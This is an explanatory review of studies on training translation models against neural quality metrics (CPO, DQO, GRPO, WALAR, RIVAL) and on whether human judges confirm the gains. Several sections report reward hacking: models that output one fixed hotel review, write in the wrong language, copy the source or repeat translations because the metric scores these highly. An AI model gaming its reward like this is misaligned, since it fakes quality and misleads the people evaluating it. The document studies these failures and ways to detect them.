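The clearest sign of gaming in these experiments involves chrF. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used chrF to choose between the GPT-4 and ALMA translations, without human references among the candidates, CPO raised chrF out of English from 49.49 to 51.11. xCOMET fell from 91.91 to 90.83 and KIWI-XXL from 81.17 to 79.37, and MetricX worsened from 1.83 to 2.00. BLEU barely changed. If the neural metrics measured quality correctly here, CPO trained ALMA to match more of the reference's characters while translating worse, and the same could happen with a neural metric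 as the target. Into English, however, the same procedure improved the scores on all five metrics.

For the neural metrics, Czech with KIWI-XXL labels comes closest to that pattern, but MetricX doesn't consistently confirm it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did no human evaluation of their models and leave it for future work. The original CPO paper's human ratings don't settle the question, because they cover only Chinese into English, and nearly all the sharp disagreements between metrics are in translation out of English.

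## What have human judges found in later models trained on metric preferences?

In some studies since the original CPO paper, people said whether they agreed with a metric's choice between two translations. In others, they rated the translations of a model trained on such choices.

### How often do people agree with the labels?

Before building MT-Pref, a set of 18,000 preference pairs in 18 translation directions, Agrawal and colleagues compared several reference-free metrics with their two linguists' scores for translations by GPT-4, ALMA-13B-R and three other systems. The average of two sizes of xCOMET did best overall. The translation it scored highest was also the linguist's favourite, or tied for favourite, in 47.0% of cases for English into German and 48.7% for Chinese into English. Based on how often each system came top, a random pick would have succeeded about 26% of the time for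 English into German and about 39% for Chinese into English, where the linguist gave more ties. The metric was therefore only modestly better than chance for Chinese into English.

The labels in MT-Pref should be more accurate than this. Each pair contains the highest- and lowest-scoring of up to six translations, and about 46% of the rejected ones came from one system, NLLB.

Agrawal and colleagues trained TowerInstruct-7B on these pairs with CPO, but nobody rated its translations. They did test whether it had learned to recognise the linguists' preferences, by checking how often it gave a higher probability to the translation a linguist ranked best than to the one ranked worst. It did so in 53.25% of cases before training, 58.50% after SFT on the chosen translations and 59.50% after CPO. These percentages imply about 400 texts, so CPO got only four more right than SFT did. A model that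 recognises good translations may also not write them, and plain DPO reached 59.50% too, despite its lower-quality output. ALMA-13B-R scored 50%, no better than chance, though some of the translations were its own, which may have skewed its probabilities.

They also trained TowerInstruct-7B with CPO on the pairs from the original CPO experiment. Its scores on neural metrics rose about as much as with MT-Pref, but its translations became significantly longer. The chosen translations in those pairs, 45% of them by GPT-4, were longer on average than the rejected ones. Agrawal and colleagues say it is unclear how much people like the habits a model learns from GPT-4 in this way.

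Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*, had people judge the training pairs. Their method, Cross-Preference Learning (CPL), extends CPO to a model that can translate a sentence either alone or with the text before it. The model writes two translations under each condition, and COMET-22 scores them against a human reference. Annotators who didn't know which translation had been chosen and which rejected then gave each translation in 200 English-to-Spanish pairs a score out of 100. They scored the chosen translation higher in 112 pairs, the rejected one higher in 66, and the two equally in 22.

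The 66 pairs are label noise, meaning their labels are wrong. If all pairs count equally, they cancel out 66 of the 112 correct pairs, leaving 46. CPO can't record ties, so the other 22 pairs train the model on a preference that the annotators didn't have.

COMET agreed with human judges 63% of the time, excluding ties. Kanojia and colleagues found 56 to 58% agreement for reference-free metrics on different texts, and a metric that uses a human translation ought to do better. Li and colleagues also discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.2 points, whereas the original CPO recipe keeps them.

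Some of the 66 disagreements are probably the annotators' mistakes. Suppose an annotator recognises the better of two similar translations 80% of the time, and makes errors unrelated to the metric's. Agreement of 63% would then mean the metric is right about 72% of the time. The annotators gave the chosen translations an average score of 74.97 and the rejected ones 72.79, so the training data favoured quality only slightly.

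### Did the trained models translate better?

People did notice an improvement from Direct Quality Optimization (DQO), a version of DPO. Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, applied it to a 500-million-parameter Nvidia model that translates English into 30 languages. The model wrote 65 translations of each of 8,000 English texts. The one that CometKiwi scored highest became the chosen translation, and a random pick from those with clearly lower scores became the rejected one. After training on these pairs, the model translated a fresh set of texts, and the process ran for five rounds. DQO therefore falls between CPO, which uses one fixed set of pairs, and reinforcement learning.

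The training pairs covered only Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For the human evaluation, Uhlig and colleagues chose two unrelated languages, Japanese and Lithuanian, to see whether the improvement carried over. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 100 segments per language, made before and after training. The table shows the average MQM penalty for these translations (lower is better) and the metric scores for the full test set (0 to 100).

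| Target language | CometKiwi (labelled the pairs) | COMET-22 | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, before | 85.45 | 89.18 | 6.26 |
| Japanese, after | 86.29 | 90.19 | 5.22 |
| Lithuanian, before | 83.44 | 87.42 | 6.40 |
| Lithuanian, after | 84.90 | 89.10 | 5.03 |

The penalty fell by 17% for Japanese and 21% for Lithuanian, and both changes were statistically significant. But a few very bad segments can affect the result a lot in a sample of 100. This version of MQM adds 25 penalty points for a segment that isn't a translation at all. In Lithuanian, the number of these segments fell from three to one, which accounts for 0.5 of the 1.37-point improvement.

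BLEU also rose in 29 of the 30 languages, so DQO mostly avoided the conflict between neural and lexical metrics that CPO often produced in translation out of English. Latvian normally respells foreign names. Uhlig and colleagues noticed that the original model did this only occasionally, while the trained model did it almost every time, although the preference pairs included no Latvian. They suggest the model had already learned the convention and training made it more likely to apply it.

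Li and colleagues' results for Spanish are much less clear. They compared an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned for translation with the same model after CPL. Annotators scored translations of 200 test sentences, and GPT-5 graded translations of 1,200 on the same 100-point scale.

| Input to the model | Gain on COMET-22, en→es | Gain according to GPT-5 | Gain according to people, en→es |
|---|---|---|---|
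| Sentence alone | +0.65 | +1.99 | +0.06 |
| Sentence with preceding text | +0.65 | +1.58 | +0.90 |

The COMET gain was the same under both conditions, but the annotators saw almost no improvement when the model translated sentences alone, the condition in which GPT-5's scores rose more. Li and colleagues conclude that people perceived genuine gains, but they give neither a significance test nor the number of annotators. If the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points across sentences, the average over 200 sentences would have a standard error of 0.7 points. Even the gain of 0.90 could then be due to chance, and the annotation could have missed a real gain of about a point.

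### Preference-trained systems at WMT25

WMT's 2025 competition covers more systems, but its comparisons are less controlled. In the findings, Kocmi and colleagues list 13 entries that used some form of preference tuning, eight of which also used MBR decoding. The list doesn't separate CPO from DPO or show what labelled the preference pairs, so it is evidence about preference training in general.

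For most languages, the automatic ranking, AutoRank, combines scores from CometKiwi, xCOMET, MetricX and two large language models used as graders. The best system gets 1, and higher numbers are worse.

Two of the entries that people judged used preference tuning and list no processing of the output afterwards. One was Yandex's, for English into Russian, where six annotators judged 18 systems and produced 400 judgements for each. Yandex's system tied for fourth among them on AutoRank but came ninth in the human ranking. Gaming the metric could explain this fall, but a fall of this size can also happen without preference tuning. UvA-MT, whose developers list supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning, had the same AutoRank and came tenth in the human ranking.

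The other entry, CUNI-MH-v2 from Charles University, ranked higher with human judges than on automatic metrics. It had the worst AutoRank of the 19 systems judged for English into Czech and of the 20 for Czech into German, but human judges placed it 15th in both language pairs.

Shy-hunyuan-MT also used preference tuning without reranking, but its developers added reinforcement learning with xCOMET as part of the reward, so its results don't show the effect of preference pairs alone.

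Reranking can make it hard to isolate the effect of preference tuning, as a comparison of CUNI-MH-v2 and Laniqo shows. Both teams started from EuroLLM-9B and report using preference tuning, but Laniqo also used MBR decoding and quality estimation to choose the final output.

| System | AutoRank, en→cs | Human score, en→cs | AutoRank, cs→de | Human score, cs→de |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUNI-MH-v2 | 12.1 | 71.0 | 14.2 | 77.2 |
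| Laniqo | 8.8 | 66.1 | 10.3 | 70.0 |

AutoRank placed Laniqo above CUNI-MH-v2 in both directions, but people favoured CUNI-MH-v2. In the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Laniqo did better for English into Czech on CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, while both language-model graders scored CUNI-MH-v2 higher. The teams' training differed in other ways too, and Kocmi and colleagues record only one annotator for each of these language pairs. But the Italian results, from seven annotators, show a similar disagreement between people and metrics. People gave Laniqo 53.4 and the organisers' own run of EuroLLM-9B 56.6, although Laniqo had a far better AutoRank (7.6 against 15.2).

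Cohere's entry, CommandA-WMT, is closer to a before-and-after test because the organisers also ran the original Command A. But Cohere added MBR decoding and a reasoning step as well as preference tuning.

| Direction | AutoRank before | AutoRank after | Human score before | Human score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English into Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English into Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
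| Czech into Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English into Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech into German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English into Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank improved every time. People ranked the new version clearly higher in the first three directions and clearly lower in the last two. The Italian difference was too small to be sure of. English into Korean, which annotators judged with MQM, also showed a small gain that could be due to chance.

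In Egyptian Arabic, the human score fell by more than half while CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX all improved. Of the two language-model graders, Command A rated the new version higher than the original, and GPT-4.1 rated it lower. Kocmi and colleagues found that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that quality estimation metrics would probably miss because they usually receive no information about the target language. Kocmi and colleagues don't say whether CommandA-WMT did this, but it would explain the result. It is impossible to tell whether the preference tuning or the MBR decoding was responsible.

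Some reranked systems do well with human judges. In English-to-Chinese translation, Algharb, which combined preference tuning with MBR decoding, ranked fourth on AutoRank but first in the human evaluation.

### Real gains of uncertain size

Including ALMA-13B-R but excluding the reranked systems, these studies report human ratings from before and after preference training for four translation directions. Raters saw a clear improvement in Chinese into English, English into Japanese and English into Lithuanian, and at most a small one in English into Spanish. Training on a metric's preferences can therefore improve translations in ways people notice, even when a sizeable minority of the labels are wrong.

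None of these studies can show whether the metrics measured the size of the improvement correctly. Lithuanian gained 1.46 points on CometKiwi while its MQM penalty fell by 1.37. If a CometKiwi gain of that size normally came with a fall of 2 points in systems that hadn't trained on the metric, about a third of the gain would not reflect better translation, but if the normal fall were 1 point, CometKiwi would have understated the improvement. Uhlig and colleagues had no figure for the usual fall. Lithuanian did improve more than Japanese on both the metric and the human score, as expected. In Li and colleagues' study, identical COMET gains came with different gains in human scores, but the human scores are too uncertain to prove that COMET was wrong.

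Human evidence is thinnest for CPO in translation out of English. Spanish is the only target language in these studies for which people rated translations from English both before and after training, and that model was trained with an extension of CPO. The studies include no such ratings for the original experiment's five target languages. Czech readers judged CUNI-MH-v2 at WMT25, but not the model it started from. DQO raised neural metric scores in all 30 of its languages, but people have rated translations in only two of them.

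## What happens when a model is trained harder against a metric?

In the original CPO experiment, the two labelling metrics scored about 60,000 translations, all of which existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new translations for the metric to score. If the metric wrongly rewards something the model writes, the model will write it more often and be rewarded again. Reinforcement learning is a different procedure from CPO, but experiments with it show which faults the metrics have and how far training can exploit them.

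Much recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several translations of one source, and each gets an advantage:

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If a model writes in the wrong language 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight translations will include a wrong-language one. If the other seven are correct and tie, and the metric scores the wrong-language one slightly higher, its advantage is about 2.6 and theirs about −0.4. A lead of 0.05 points gives the same values as a lead of 5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the lead. The update makes wrong-language translations a little more common, so they appear in more groups, and later updates make them more common still. Scores in real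 groups also vary for other reasons, which weakens the effect.

CPO also does not use the size of the score difference between candidates, but its candidates never change. If 1% of them are in the wrong language at the start, that share stays the same throughout training.

### BLEURT and the hotel review

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported an early and extreme case in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They trained small translation models on human translations in the ordinary way, then continued with minimum risk training, targeting one metric at a time and using 12 candidate translations for each source.

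When the model was trained against BLEURT for English-to-German translation, it largely stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it wrote the same garbled German review praising a hotel's location and staff. For another 386, it wrote the same review with one letter capitalised differently. BLEURT scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, and this review scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you".

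The failure was clear from every other metric that compared the output with the reference. When BLEURT peaked, 15% above its starting value, BLEU had fallen to zero. COMET, BERTScore (which compares the meanings of individual words) and UniTE (another metric trained on human ratings) had all gone from positive to negative.

The English–German training data contained many hotel reviews, so the model could easily produce one. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's own training data had a similar imbalance, which would explain why it gave them good scores. Once BLEURT had rewarded the review for some sentences, the model became more likely to produce it for others, regardless of their content. This took a while, with the BLEURT score peaking after 5,750 training steps, whereas a model trained on COMET reached its highest COMET score after 550.

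The collapse also depended on the metric and the translation direction. Training on BLEURT caused another collapse in English-to-Chinese translation, but for translation into English it raised COMET and UniTE scores as well. Training on BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, led a German-to-English model to write "Mallorca!" over and over. Training on COMET for English-to-German translation caused no collapse, and it raised COMET by 13% and UniTE by about 10% but lowered BLEU by 15%.

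Two changes prevented the BLEURT collapse: giving ordinary imitation of human translations 40 to 60% of the weight in the loss, and adding BERTScore or COMET to the target. With BLEURT alone, the German output was only as varied as if the model had picked from about 96 sentences with equal probability. With either metric added, nearly every output was different.

### Rewards that never see a reference

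*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used older relatives of CometKiwi, which, unlike BLEURT, have no human translation to compare with. The model generated eight translations of each source and was trained to imitate the one with the highest score. The updated model then generated the next batch. This resembles the imitation half of CPO, except that the candidates change as the model is updated.

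In one Chinese-to-English example, a correct translation of a heading about drinking Red Label whisky scored 2.84. A version that added an invented list of advice about responsible drinking scored 5.60, and a translation into German instead of English scored 4.58. Such errors stayed rare for much of training and then surged. The worst case was a version of NLLB-1.3B trained on Ukrainian, Czech and English. Its average BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4, mostly because it wrote in the wrong language. Its COMET score still rose from 71.2 to 73.6, even though COMET compares translations with references.

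He et al. then rejected any candidate in the wrong language or of implausible length, and BLEURT rose to 65.9 instead. But the same reward had raised Llama 2's BLEURT score by 11 points on the same languages without this filter, so a fault in the metric does little harm if the model being trained rarely triggers it.

### WALAR: the same faults in newer metrics

Newer metrics have similar faults. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve translation for languages with few human translations to learn from, so they needed a reward that used only the source. They chose the 2024 version of MetricX, which gives a penalty from 0 (perfect) to 25.

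MetricX missed several kinds of serious error. Its penalties run from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst. For an English sentence about gymnastics that was meant to be translated into Chinese, it gave a Korean translation a penalty of 2.36, an English paraphrase 3.08 and a Chinese translation with an invented ending 2.05. xCOMET gave the Korean translation 97.9 out of 100 and the Chinese one 81.1. In another English-to-Chinese example, MetricX gave an English paraphrase a penalty of only 0.66. COMET may have a related weakness. *COMET-poly* (2025) gave a version of COMET a second translation of the same source, and some of the largest improvements in its scoring came where the first translation had copied the source, changed a number or added an explanation.

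Liu and colleagues don't give scores for correct translations, so their examples show only that the metrics failed to penalise these errors. Their training experiment showed that MetricX could also favour such errors. When they used GRPO to train LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter translation model, with MetricX as the only reward, the share of output in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. In some translation directions, the model copied the source sentence, and MetricX gave the copy a perfect score. Liu and colleagues don't report how much of the wrong-language output was copied.

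A much smaller model, with 500 million parameters, learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference, and Liu and colleagues think it treated the second copy as a human reference that matched the first. Their larger models did not repeat their translations.

Their remedy, WALAR, adds two terms to the reward. The first is a language check. A program identifies the language of the translation, and if it is the wrong one, the reward is −25, whatever MetricX says. The second is word alignment, which checks for missing and added content. A multilingual language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the method links source and translation words whose lists are similar. Precision is the number of links divided by the length of the translation, recall is the number divided by the length of the source, and the alignment score combines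 them:

alignment = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The full reward is 20 times this score minus the MetricX penalty. Suppose a ten-word source has a ten-word translation with nine links. Precision and recall are both 0.9, so alignment contributes 18 points. If the model adds ten invented words, precision drops to 0.45 and alignment contributes only 12 points. This six-point loss is far larger than any likely reduction in the MetricX penalty. Copied source words also align well, so another program masks any words in other languages before the method counts links.

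The table shows results for translation from seven languages, including English, Arabic and Swahili. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that counts word pieces. xCOMET uses reference translations here, and Liu and colleagues gave output in the wrong language the lowest possible xCOMET score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaMAX) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
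| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

With only the language check added, xCOMET rose by five points over the original model while spBLEU fell by more than three. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to added content, though this output was slightly shorter than the original model's. Word alignment brought the length close to the references' average of 62 tokens and raised spBLEU by nearly six points, but lowered xCOMET slightly.

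The alignment term is an imperfect measure. It may favour literal translations, which would also tend to raise spBLEU, so human judgement matters. Native speakers compared translations from the full WALAR model and the original LLaMAX, shown in random order. They preferred WALAR in 42% of cases and the original in 24% for Azerbaijani into Portuguese, and in 51% and 10% for English into Kannada. The rest were ties. Liu and colleagues don't say how many sentences or annotators this involved, but Gemini 3 Flash also graded translations in over 1,400 directions and gave WALAR an average score of 67 out of 100, compared with 57 for the original.

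### RIVAL: updating the reward during training

WALAR fixes faults that somebody has already noticed. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to make the reward adapt as new faults appear. They worked on Chinese video subtitles and trained their own reward model instead of using a standard metric. The reward model learned to tell GPT-4o's English translations from those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and was right for 99.5% of pairs.

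That accuracy did not last once the Qwen model began training on the reward. The model's reward kept rising, but its translations, as judged by GPT-4o, first approached the quality of GPT-4o's own and then fell further behind. Some contained sentences with no basis in the source. The only mistakes in the reward model's training data were the Qwen model's original ones, so the reward model couldn't detect the new kinds that appeared as the Qwen model trained.

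RIVAL alternates between training a translation model and training the reward model that scores it. After each round of translation training, the reward model trains again on the translator's latest output, mixed with some older output, and learns to rate it below GPT-4o's translations. The translator then trains against the updated reward. On a scale from 1 to 4, GPT-4o rated the translator's accuracy at 2.52 at the start, then 2.69, 3.28 and 3.06 over three rounds. Plain fine-tuning on GPT-4o's translations reached 2.97.

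Updating the reward helped, but the third round undid part of the gain. In that round, GPT-4o's ratings fell on all four criteria while the CometKiwi score rose from 66.27 to 66.49. GPT-4o had supplied the translations that the reward model learned to favour, so its ratings may partly measure resemblance to its own style. Li, Yu and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of three human raters and report close agreement.

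For news and other written text, they tested a second version of the reward model that also predicted each translation's BLEU score. CometKiwi was not part of either reward. These are the results for English into Chinese:

| Round | BLEU, original reward | CometKiwi, original reward | BLEU, with predicted BLEU | CometKiwi, with predicted BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.50 | 65.41 | 31.50 | 65.41 |
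| First | 33.34 | 69.64 | 34.76 | 69.12 |
| Second | 31.74 | 70.83 | 38.62 | 69.72 |
| Third | 30.14 | 71.91 | 39.39 | 72.60 |

Researchers disagree about what a falling BLEU score means when a model is trained to maximise other metrics. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) saw BLEU drop quickly when they rewarded only COMET or CometKiwi. They call this reward hacking and attribute it to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. They stopped it by adding BLEU to the reward. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) argues that a lower BLEU score is expected when the reward leaves BLEU out.

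RIVAL's results don't settle this, but they show that the drop was avoidable. The version that predicted BLEU ended with slightly higher CometKiwi and much higher BLEU scores, so the model did not have to lose word overlap to score well on CometKiwi.

### When no collapse occurs

Most developers would notice a model that writes hotel reviews or answers in Korean. It is harder to judge a milder case, in which scores rise a little and nothing obviously breaks. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*. They applied GRPO to two sizes of NLLB, an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network reads the source and another writes the translation. The reward was the average of the CometKiwi score and the LaBSE score, the second of which measures how close the source and the translation are in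 meaning.

In the main experiment, chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, rose for all 13 target languages. For four of these languages, bilingual annotators compared the smaller model's translations of 50 sentences from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

| Target language | Gain in chrF++ | Preferred trained model | Preferred original | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
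| Traditional Chinese | +3.94 | 68% | 8% | 24% |
| Bengali | +1.98 | 20% | 31% | 49% |
| Turkish | +0.91 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Polish | +0.41 | 35% | 41% | 24% |

Only the result for Traditional Chinese was statistically significant. NLLB is known to confuse Traditional with Simplified characters, so some of that gain may come from using the right script more often. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that people don't notice small gains in chrF++. That may be true, but the test was too small to show that the models were equally good in the other three languages. In Turkish, annotators preferred each model 21 times, but with many more sentences, either model could plausibly have won 35 to 65% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

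In Bengali, annotators preferred the original 14 times and the trained model only nine, even though the trained model scored almost two points higher on chrF++. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suggest that training may have introduced changes that raise metric scores but that readers don't value. The result could also be chance, since the difference is only five sentences and each sentence had one annotator.

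Training on Tibetan carried a different risk. The researchers tested the reward on six versions of each translation, from the human reference down to nonsense. CometKiwi's scores had almost no correlation with quality (0.12), while LaBSE's correlation was 0.89. A short training run still raised chrF++ by three points, but a longer one of 10,000 steps pushed the score below 2. This happened partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the sampled translations' scores. Late in training those scores were nearly the same, so trivial differences produced large updates. The failure came from the training method as well as the metric, and the researchers avoided it by keeping the best version of the model from earlier in the run.

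### How much of this applies to CPO?

CPO can learn a metric's fault only if the fault affects the candidates it compares. In the original experiment, the candidates came from professionals and capable models, so probably very few were in the wrong language or untranslated. The training run was also short, and each update included an imitation term. Imitation prevented the collapse in Yan and colleagues' experiment, but their models imitated human translations. CPO imitates whichever candidate the metric scored highest, so its imitation term is a weaker safeguard.

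Training only a small set of added parameters, as CPO did, may also limit the damage. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained NLLB this way and found that a penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference in two languages. But their Tibetan model collapsed even though they trained only added parameters there too.

Most of this protection comes from the setup of the particular CPO experiment, not from the loss. Kanojia and colleagues found metrics scoring fluent Russian above correct Kazakh, and CPO pairs built from such scores would train the model to avoid correct Kazakh. Sampling new candidates after each round and labelling them with the same metric would also restore the feedback loop of reinforcement learning. This loop does not necessarily make translations worse. Professional translators found fewer errors after Uhlig and colleagues ran five such rounds with DQO.

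One WALAR experiment comes close to comparing training on fixed data with training on fresh output. Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations per source from the original LLaMAX, kept the one with the highest full WALAR reward, and fine-tuned the model on those. Across all directions, this gave 70% of the spBLEU gain from reinforcement learning and 36% of the xCOMET gain. Training on a fixed set therefore brought smaller gains, but the comparison can't show whether it would also have taught the model fewer of MetricX's faults, because the reward already included the language check and word alignment.

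The collapses are weak evidence about subtler biases. CPO can learn to prefer slightly shorter sentences or GPT-4's phrasing without ever producing an absurd translation, because ordinary good candidates differ in these ways. A language check would not catch such a preference. If CPO does learn one, the result would probably resemble the Bengali model more than the hotel review. The Bengali model's scores rose on chrF++ and COMET-22, but its readers saw no clear improvement.

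## Can a second neural metric detect the gaming?

The Bengali model's COMET-22 score rose even though COMET-22 was not part of its reward. This is a problem for the standard advice to train on one metric and evaluate with another, which is based on the idea that a translation that exploits a fault in the first metric should gain nothing on the second.

A second neural metric can detect the gaming only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Pombal and colleagues note that researchers often leave this assumption unstated. They doubt that it holds for neural translation metrics, because these share so much training data.

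### What related errors do to the check

A short calculation shows how much the assumption matters. Take several translations of one source, and write their scores on two metrics as

M₁ = Q + B₁

M₂ = Q + B₂

where Q is the quality of a translation and B₁ and B₂ are the errors, or biases, of the two metrics. Suppose that Q, B₁ and B₂ are jointly normal, each with a variance of 1, and that neither bias depends on quality. Suppose also that the two biases have a covariance of 0.5, so the second metric tends to overrate the same translations as the first.

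Now let the first metric alone choose the translations. Under these assumptions, each one-point gain on M₁ brings an average gain in any other quantity equal to its covariance with M₁ divided by the variance of M₁, which is 1 + 1 = 2. So

real gain = cov(Q, M₁) / var(M₁) = 1/2 = 0.5

gain on the second metric = cov(M₂, M₁) / var(M₁) = (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75

The first metric rises by twice the real gain, and the second by one and a half times the real gain. If the covariance between the biases were 0, the second metric would rise by 0.5 and match the real gain on average, but if it were 1, the second metric would be no more useful than the first.

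The check gets worse as the candidates get closer in quality. In this table each bias keeps a variance of 1, and the gain on the first metric is always one point.

| Variance of quality | Covariance of the biases | Real gain | Gain on the second metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

In the last row, the gain on the second metric is six times the real gain. A strong translation model produces candidates like these, where most are good and few are much better than the rest.

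Adding more metrics doesn't help if they all share the problem. If ten more metrics each had a covariance of 0.5 with the first, each would rise by 0.75 on average, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

The correlation between two metrics doesn't show whether the check works either. In the first example it is 1.5/2 = 0.75, the same figure that Pombal and colleagues found for COMET and BLEURT. But two metrics with unrelated biases, each with a variance of one-third, would also have a correlation of 0.75. The real gain and the gain on the second metric would then both be 0.75, so the check would work perfectly. Distinguishing these cases requires human ratings.

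Real scores won't follow a normal distribution exactly, and a metric's bias may well depend on quality, so the figures are only illustrative. Even without those assumptions, a second metric overstates the gain whenever it tends to overrate the translations that the first metric selects.

### Choosing with one metric and checking with the rest

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested the standard advice with human raters. They had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each source text in 14 translation directions, then used one metric at a time to choose among them. They used MBR decoding with metrics that need a reference, and took the highest-scoring candidate with reference-free metrics. They tried 17 metrics, three of them built for African or Indian languages. The baseline was the translation Gemini produced by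 taking the most probable token at each step. The experiment involved no training, so it is evidence about choosing among finished translations, not about CPO.

However, it includes both metrics that labelled the original CPO pairs, KIWI-XXL and the largest xCOMET. The table shows average scores over all 14 directions. Lower MetricX scores are better. The last row is for an ensemble, a group of metrics used together to make each choice.

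| Chosen by | KIWI-XXL | xCOMET | MetricX | COMET-22 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (ordinary output) | 76.8 | 82.3 | 1.58 | 85.2 | 77.3 |
| KIWI-XXL | 85.5 | 86.6 | 1.43 | 85.2 | 76.7 |
| xCOMET | 80.8 | 89.9 | 1.25 | 85.0 | 76.6 |
| MetricX | 79.0 | 85.5 | 0.66 | 84.9 | 76.6 |
| COMET-22 | 79.3 | 84.7 | 1.40 | 87.4 | 78.1 |
| Ensemble | 79.5 | 85.2 | 1.09 | 86.4 | 79.2 |

Each metric's score improved most when that metric was used to choose the translations, but several other scores improved too. Choosing with KIWI-XXL raised the xCOMET score by 4.3 points, over half of the 7.6-point gain from choosing with xCOMET itself, and also improved the score on Google's MetricX. A developer who chose with KIWI-XXL and checked with xCOMET or MetricX would have concluded that the translations were better. By the conversion used earlier for CPO's gains, even a 2.4-point gain on xCOMET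 would normally agree with human judgement more than 90% of the time.

Human raters did not find such an improvement. They marked errors under MQM in 400 segments for each of six directions: English into German, Hausa, Hindi, Malayalam and Swahili, and Chinese into English. The same rater scored every version of a segment, so differences in strictness between raters did not affect the comparison. The raters did not generally rate translations chosen with a single metric as better than the ordinary output.

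In four cases, the raters found the chosen translations significantly worse than the ordinary output. The metrics used to choose them were MetricX for Chinese into English, the reference-free MetricX and an Indian-language version of COMET for English into Malayalam, and an African-language version of CometKiwi for English into Swahili. Other neural metrics, including xCOMET, had scored those translations as significantly better than the ordinary output.

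To save money, Kovacs and colleagues had people rate the translations selected by KIWI-XXL, xCOMET and COMET-22 in only two translation directions. The next table gives the average MQM penalties for those directions by type of text (lower is better).

| Text | Ordinary output | KIWI-XXL | xCOMET | MetricX | COMET-22 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| en→de, news | 1.95 | 3.74 | 2.52 | 3.47 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
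| en→de, user reviews | 3.66 | 4.07 | 3.11 | 3.30 | 3.90 | 2.81 |
| en→de, social media | 1.29 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.04 |
| en→de, speech | 3.59 | 3.83 | 5.43 | 3.37 | 2.97 | 2.88 |
| zh→en, news | 3.56 | 4.16 | 3.83 | 3.90 | 3.36 | 3.90 |
| zh→en, user reviews | 2.28 | 2.62 | 2.83 | 2.93 | 2.45 | 2.06 |
| zh→en, manuals | 1.70 | 2.21 | 2.28 | 2.60 | 2.01 | 1.58 |

Translations selected with KIWI-XXL had a higher penalty than the ordinary output for all seven types of text, and those selected with xCOMET did for six. Each figure covers only part of the 400 segments, and each translation had one rater, so individual differences are unreliable. But such a consistent pattern is hard to reconcile with the large gains that each metric shows for translations selected with the other.

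Some second metrics would have given a warning. BLEURT fell when KIWI-XXL, xCOMET or MetricX was used for selection, and COMET-22 fell slightly or stayed level. But BLEURT also rose by 0.8 points when COMET-22 was used, although raters saw no general improvement. Human ratings would have been needed to show which metric to trust, and the second metric was supposed to replace them.

### Fluent mistakes

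Two metrics can favour the same wrong translation, as they did for one Chinese sentence. In the source text, a customer has phoned to ask whether an order has been sent, and the sentence that follows means roughly "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon". Gemini's ordinary translation was accurate, with one minor fluency error. MBR decoding chose the same alternative with MetricX as with xCOMET, a version in which the seller says that "they don't have it in stock yet". The rater gave this version 10 penalty points for accuracy and one for fluency.

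Kovacs and colleagues then scored both versions against the human reference. MetricX gave the wrong translation a penalty of 0.26 and the right one 0.66, while xCOMET gave the wrong one 1.000 out of 1 and the right one 0.999. A developer who chose a translation with either metric and checked it with the other would therefore have missed the mistake.

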